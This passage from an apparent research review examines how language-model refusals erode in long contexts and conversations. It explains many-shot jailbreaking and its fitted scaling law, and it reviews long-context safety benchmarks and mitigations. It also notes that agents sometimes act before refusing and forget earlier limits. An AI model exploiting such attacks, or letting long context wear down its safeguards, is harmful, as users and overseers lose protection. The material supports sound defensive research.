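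GPT-5 is the best example of a model that keeps refusing in long contexts, but nobody checked whether it could still do harmless tasks at 150,000 tokens. The study also accessed the models through commercial services that may run their own safety filters, and those filters could keep refusal rates high even if the model itself became less likely to refuse.

Random tokens are also unusually disruptive. GPT-4.1-nano did better on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction or Wikipedia articles than when it was random tokens, and it did worst when the padding was a list of other tasks. The headline figures may therefore overstate the effect of ordinary text of the same length.

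Hadeliya and colleagues also moved the padding in front of the task, which brings the task closer to the model's response. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast then lost performance more slowly. They suggest that attention across a very large gap is rare in training. The comparison measured how much of the harmful task the agents completed, so it is evidence about how distance affects ability but only weak evidence about refusal.

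Agents sometimes refused only after using a tool, so they could have done part of the harm before they stopped. In Grok 4 Fast, the share of these late refusals grew with context length.

Agents may also forget earlier instructions, including limits on what they should do. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, though OpenAI gave no token counts.

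### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

OpenAI published no measurements with that statement. Two months later it announced an update that it said cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80% (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). OpenAI also said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations, according to The Decoder (*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*).

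Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the decline in safe responses in three open models: GPT-oss-20B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 26B. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful goals. Depending on the model and the goal, 85 to 100% of responses were safe at the first turn, 38 to 61% at the sixth and 15 to 44% at the fifty-first.

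These figures count turns, which are a poor guide to token position. In every combination of model and goal, safety fell more over the first five exchanges than over the next 45. The first few messages probably take up only a few thousand tokens, while the later ones reach much farther into the context window. If late positions were the main cause, more of the decline should come later. The simulated user also kept returning to the goal, so a version of the request was usually close to the decision token.

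The history of the conversation is a more likely cause. Once a model has made a concession, that concession is part of the text it continues, much like the harmful openings in tests of response depth. As the long conversations went on, a classifier labelled more of the user's messages safe while the model's responses became less safe, so increasingly explicit requests can't explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis caution that a user can pursue a harmful goal indirectly through harmless-looking messages, and that turn count, accumulated messages and earlier responses change together in their experiment.

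Two studies found a similar pattern without using long contexts. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) ran 6,300 conversations of at most five to seven turns with seven older models and found that harm rose steadily with conversation length. Its main measure counts a conversation as harmful if any turn is harmful, so extra turns can raise it even if each response is as safe as the last. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that conversations became about equally harmful whether or not they had begun with a firm refusal.

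One could separate the effect of turns from that of tokens by giving a model the same number of tokens in a few long messages and in many short ones, with the same request at the end. A drop in refusals that depended on the number of messages would suggest that the history of the conversation was the cause, while one that depended on the number of tokens would suggest dilution or position.

### Why no boundary is visible

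The companies that train these models could run such comparisons most easily, and they publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Searches in December 2026 found no system card from that year that reports refusal rates by context length. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 separates single-turn from multi-turn tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card uses conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when risk emerges from the broader context instead of an explicit request. This is encouraging for requests like the scattered fragments, but it doesn't show how context length affects refusal.

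Testing whether refusal weakens beyond the context lengths used in refusal training requires knowing those lengths. The developers of GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast advertise context windows but haven't disclosed a safety-training length. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate began to fall after about 5,000 tokens of padding, but the measured curve alone doesn't show why. The fall would be good evidence that refusal weakens beyond the training length if the model's refusal examples ended near 5,000 tokens. If they went up to 100,000, dilution or the random tokens would be a better explanation, since training had covered the lengths where refusals fell.

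A study that tests only at zero, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens also can't show whether the refusal rate drops suddenly at 3,000 tokens or declines gradually up to 16,000. Comparing models doesn't help much either, because they also differ in architecture, the amount of safety data and any filters around them.

An open model with public refusal data, such as Olmo 3, would be a better subject. A researcher could count the tokens in its longest refusal example, then test refusals and harmless tasks at closely spaced lengths above and below that number. If refusals dropped sharply near that length while performance on harmless tasks held steady, that would suggest the length of the training examples limits refusal, but something else in the model might change at the same length. To rule that out, the researcher would have to train copies of one model on refusal examples of different lengths and see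 whether the drop moves.

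## Training experiments with long-context safety data

Nobody seems to have trained copies of one model on refusal examples of different lengths, but several groups have trained models on safety examples much longer than usual. Their results give some idea of what a direct comparison of lengths would show.

### Closing the gap and moving it

The gap at context length L is the share of harmful requests a model refuses in a short chat minus the share it refuses at length L. Suppose developers raise the maximum length of the refusal examples from T to T′ tokens. The new training closes the gap if the refusal rate stays level beyond T′ to the end of the context window. It moves the gap to longer contexts if the rate stays level up to about T′ and then declines much as it used to after T.

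For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests in contexts of up to 8,000 tokens might refuse 95% of them at that length and 60% at 32,000. After training on refusals in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, it might refuse 95% there too. If the training fixed the drop in refusals at longer contexts, the model will also refuse about 95% at 128,000 tokens. If the drop now just starts at a longer context, the model will refuse about 60% at 128,000 tokens, since that is four times the new training length, just as 32,000 was four times the old one. A test at 32,000 tokens can't distinguish between these two cases.

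Training on longer examples could also shrink the gap at every length without removing it, as it did in the small transformers that Izzo and colleagues studied.

A useful test therefore has to go well past T′, which the test of the Gemini probe trained on long prompts did not do. It also has to include the curve from before the training, because a model that gains 10 points at every length still declines as steeply with length as it did before.

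### Safety training at 32,000 tokens

*LongSafetyBench* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on long texts, divided into ten tasks. In one task, a harmful statement appears in an unrelated document and the model is asked a question about it. In another, the model reads a crime novel and is asked to explain how the culprit could escape the law. Most questions have four options, and only one both recognizes the harm and responds safely.

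They then fine-tuned two models on 11,000 samples from four of the tasks. The share of safe answers rose from 38% to 74% in Llama 3 8B, whose context window they had extended from 8K to 32K tokens, and from 43% to 73% in InternLM2.5 7B. Some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data. On the question about escaping the law, Llama's share of safe answers rose from 8% to 89%.

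The models did worse on other tasks after training, including one from the training data that asks them to pick out several harmful statements scattered among harmless ones. Safe answers on this task fell from 14% to 1% in Llama and from 23% to 14% in InternLM. In theory, scattered harm should be harder to learn than a single plain request. But Llama recognized harm in this task slightly more often after training, so the wording of the options may be part of the problem.

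A 2025 revision of the paper is titled *LongSafety* after its new training dataset, which has 17,000 samples of eight kinds. Huang and colleagues trained six models on sequences of 32,000 tokens and tested them at that length and at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Two of the six show opposite patterns. The table gives their gains in percentage points over the same model before training.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
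|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

Llama's gain had almost disappeared at four times the training length, as we would expect if training had only moved the gap to longer contexts. Qwen's gain was the same at every length, so its curve rose without changing shape. This looks more like closing the gap than Llama's result does, but it isn't enough to show that the gap closed.

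Before training, the models' scores didn't fall consistently as the texts got longer, so there was no clear gap for training to close or move.

### What the longer settings test

The baselines may be uneven partly because the researchers cut tokens from the middle of texts that exceeded the length limit. For example, if a 100,000-token document has a harmful statement somewhere inside it, the model receives only the first and last 16,000 tokens at the 32,000-token setting, so the statement is missing about two-thirds of the time. Answering that the text contains no such statement still counts as a failure, so the shortest setting can be the hardest.

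Many of the test texts are also too short to be affected by the settings. The average across all texts is about 41,900 words, or roughly 56,000 tokens, but a few very long novels raise it. In three of the ten tasks, no text is longer than about 22,000 tokens. In two others, texts range from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, and roughly two-thirds are no longer than 32,000. At least 40% of the overall score therefore comes from texts that are identical at all three settings.

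Identical texts should give identical answers, so the 6-point drop in Llama's average gain must come from the remaining texts. The gain on those texts must have shrunk by at least 10 points.

The longest texts are mostly the crime novels, which average 93,250 words, or about 124,000 tokens. The harmful question comes after the novel, right before the model answers. The 128,000-token setting therefore mainly tests requests at the end of the context, where the rotary account predicts little loss of refusal. It provides much less evidence about requests at the start of a long document.

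The multiple-choice format is a further limitation, because a model that picks the safe option from a list might still comply when it has to write its own answer. The scoring also matches an answer in the wrong format to the most similar option, and counts it as the worst option if none is similar enough. A confused model can therefore score as unsafe, and training can raise the safety score just by teaching the format.

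When Huang and colleagues hid a harmless sentence in a document, GPT-4 Turbo found it reliably. When they replaced it with a sentence recommending bank robbery, the model more often answered that the information wasn't there. They conclude that models tend to ignore harmful content in long texts. But the model may have read the sentence correctly and been reluctant to repeat it, which would be a mild form of refusal that lowered its score.

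### How much of the gain needs long safety examples

Huang and colleagues also ran a control that combined short safety data with general long-context data but included no long safety examples. It produced about 60% of the full gain, so much of the improvement doesn't require practice in responding safely to long texts. The model can learn safe behaviour on short texts and separately learn to use long ones, much as Apertus 1.5 did with general skills.

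The other 40% could be a benefit of length, but it could also come from training on similar tasks, since five of the eight kinds of training sample closely resemble tasks in the benchmark. To isolate the effect of length, the control would need the same tasks with the surrounding text removed.

*LongPO* (2025) cites an estimate that only about 0.1% of the data used to align Llama 3.1 was long. The model's developers kept the share small to protect performance on short texts. In the paper's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning and preference training on long data lowered short-context performance by 10 to 20 points on most tasks.

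*LongPO* avoids this loss by giving a model the same instruction with a long text and with a short version of that text, then training the model to prefer the answer it gave with the short version. The method was designed for general ability, but it would suit refusal well. If a model refuses a request in a short chat and complies with the same request after a long document, the refusal would be the preferred answer.

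*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) comes closest to an experiment with mixed lengths, though on a small scale. It compares safety training for Qwen2.5 7B with and without 1,970 extra prompts of up to 1,000 words. Training lowered a harmfulness score to 0.03 without the longer prompts and to 0.05 with them, compared with 0.16 for the untrained model in the latter test. The paper suggests that longer prompts may make the training signal less stable. However, the extra prompts were mostly harmless questions, and 1,000 words is short compared with current context windows.

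### A failure with a fitted law

Many-shot jailbreaking gives a sharper way to tell closing from moving, because researchers have fitted a formula to it. In this attack, the prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, followed by a new harmful request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how likely a model was to give a particular harmful response after n examples. On average,

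−log P(harmful response) = C·n^(−α) + K

A lower value on the left side of the formula means that the harmful response is more likely. C sets the starting level, and α sets how fast the value falls as examples are added. The value cannot fall below K, however many examples there are. When K is zero, the formula plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes, with intercept log C and slope −α.

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on questions about malign personality traits. About 128 examples were enough for all of them to adopt the harmful behaviour, though Llama 2's 4,096-token window limited how many examples it could take. On a set of harmful requests, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

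The same kind of law describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt, so the attack probably exploits a general ability. Researchers dispute how much of the damage comes from the examples' content and how much from the added length, so the law doesn't measure the effect of position alone.

To see what each parameter does, suppose a model gives the harmful response once the left side falls to 1, and start with C = 2.38, α = 0.25 and K = 0. The number of examples needed is C^(1/α), or about 32. The table also converts examples to tokens, at 125 tokens each. These values are illustrative.

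| Effect of safety training | Examples needed | Context length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 4,000 tokens |
| C doubles | 512 | 64,000 tokens |
| α halves | 1,024 | 128,000 tokens |
| C doubles and α halves | 262,144 | 33 million tokens |
| α falls to zero | No number is enough | No limit |
| K rises above 1 | No number is enough | No limit |

Doubling C makes the model far safer in practice, since it takes 16 times as many examples to produce the same failure. But the failure still occurs at 64,000 tokens, so training has moved the gap to longer contexts. Only the conditions in the last two rows close it.

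### What safety training changes in the law

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training has the same effect as raising C. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both made harmful responses less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but neither lowered α, so adding examples weakened the model's safety at about the same rate as before.

They then trained directly against the attack, on prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless response, and tested with up to 30 harmful examples. With both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Claude 2.0, C rose, α barely changed, and they saw no significant shift in K.

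Anil and colleagues acknowledge that raising C might be enough for a model with a limited context window. The increase would need a wide margin, though, because other kinds of attack can lower C again. Larger models may also need a larger increase, because α grew with model size on many tasks and a higher α weakens the effect of raising C. At α = 0.5, doubling C only quadruples the number of examples needed.

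In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 samples that mixed attacks and safe responses with ordinary conversations. The attacks had 8 to 65 examples and varied in how the text marked the speakers. After training, the slope was level or slightly upward on three of four test sets, including two that were not in the training data. On the fourth, it was still downward.

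The model's answers also improved after training. Given 48 harmful examples in which the assistant insulted the user, the original model responded appropriately 3 to 4% of the time, while the trained model did so 97 to 100% of the time. On one set of harmful questions, the rate of appropriate responses rose from about 55% to 98%. The trained model refused fewer harmless requests than before and could still learn a new task from examples. However, two judge models preferred the original model's answers in long ordinary conversations.

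Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to the varied speaker markings, without which the training didn't generalize. This agrees with the gains from varied placement in the experiments on response depth. The slope may also be flatter because their tests stopped at 48 examples, within the range covered in training, while Anil and colleagues tested up to three times their own training maximum. The slope could still turn downward beyond the training range.

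For the test set with a downward slope, Ackerman and Panickssery project that the trained model would start to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. This figure is rough, since extending their fitted line with the stated uncertainty in its slope gives a range of about 200 to 2,200 examples.

They didn't test the projection because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. Llama 3.1's window is 128K, so the test is possible. They suggest that if the slope did turn downward in longer attacks, training on longer attacks might fix it. That would work for any fixed window, but it would move the gap to longer contexts.

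### Long-context safety tuning in Llama 3

Meta had already trained the model against this attack during development. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on data in which safe behaviour follows demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. According to the report, this effectively neutralized even attacks with 256 demonstrations and had little or no effect on refusals of harmless requests.

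Meta tested the largest model (405 billion parameters) on two internal benchmarks. One used the attack, and the other consisted of questions about long documents containing information that could be misused. The model was safer than two unnamed competitors, although it refused more harmless requests than one of them. Meta didn't break down the violation rates by length, so the results don't show whether the slope changed.

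Later tests suggest that the protection was incomplete, at least in the smallest model. Meta's released version of Llama 3.1 8B failed with 48 examples in Ackerman and Panickssery's study. Small models might learn safety less well, since Meta found that the 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70B one. The failures might also involve kinds of harmful behaviour that Meta's training examples didn't include.

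### Keeping the safety signal near the decision token

Besides training on longer examples, a developer can put a safety signal so close to the decision token that context length matters less.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests adding one fixed example of a refused request to the prompt. Placing this example at the end, after the user's request, cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 4.2%. Placing it in the middle of the prompt cut the rate only to 42.5%, and at the start only to 58.0%. With the refusal example at the end, the success rate stayed at or below 4.2% as the number of examples in the attack grew from 32 to 256, and the model refused hardly any more harmless requests than before.

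Two versions of the same model with extra safety training on conversations did less well, with attacks succeeding 25 to 28% of the time. Their results aren't broken down by length, so it isn't clear whether the training moved the gap to different lengths or narrowed it at all lengths.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues recorded the final-token activation for a fixed harmful request and compared it with the activations of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the activation was on the harmful side when one example preceded the request, shifted steadily as examples were added, and was entirely on the harmless side with 16. The request was always at the end of the prompt, so an unfamiliar distance between the request and the decision token can't explain the shift. Recording the same activations after targeted safety training would show whether training stops the shift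 or only delays it.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used a similar principle to train a classifier that judges whether an AI agent's record of actions is unsafe. A first model reads the whole record and condenses it into 16 vectors. A second model reads the full record with those vectors attached at the end, close to where it gives its verdict. Training changes only the vectors' starting values, some small added weights and the final output layer.

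On Lu and colleagues' *LongSafety* benchmark, the classifier's score fell only from 79% to 76% as the context grew from zero to more than 8,000 words. A competing method that keeps a running written memory fell from 78% to 55%, and an ordinary fine-tuned classifier ended below 50%. The small drop is encouraging, but 8,000 words is only about 11,000 tokens, and the system detects harm rather than refusing requests.

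### Experiments still missing

A limited search in December 2026 found no study that trained refusals with skipped positions or a controlled mix of long context lengths. *LongGuard* leaves fine-tuning out of its scope.

Skipping position numbers during training would let such a study use fairly little compute. A researcher could train one copy of a model on short refusal examples, a second on the same examples with gaps of up to 30,000 position numbers, and a third on the same requests placed in real texts of up to 30,000 tokens. The second copy would learn to refuse across long distances without seeing long filler.

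All three copies would then be tested on harmful requests at the start of texts of up to 120,000 tokens, with harmless tasks as a control. If the second copy did as well as the third at 30,000 tokens, that would suggest ordinary refusal training lacks exposure to unfamiliar distances. If only the third did well, the cause would more likely be dilution or the content of the filler. Results from 30,000 to 120,000 tokens would show whether either kind of training had closed the gap or only moved it to longer texts.
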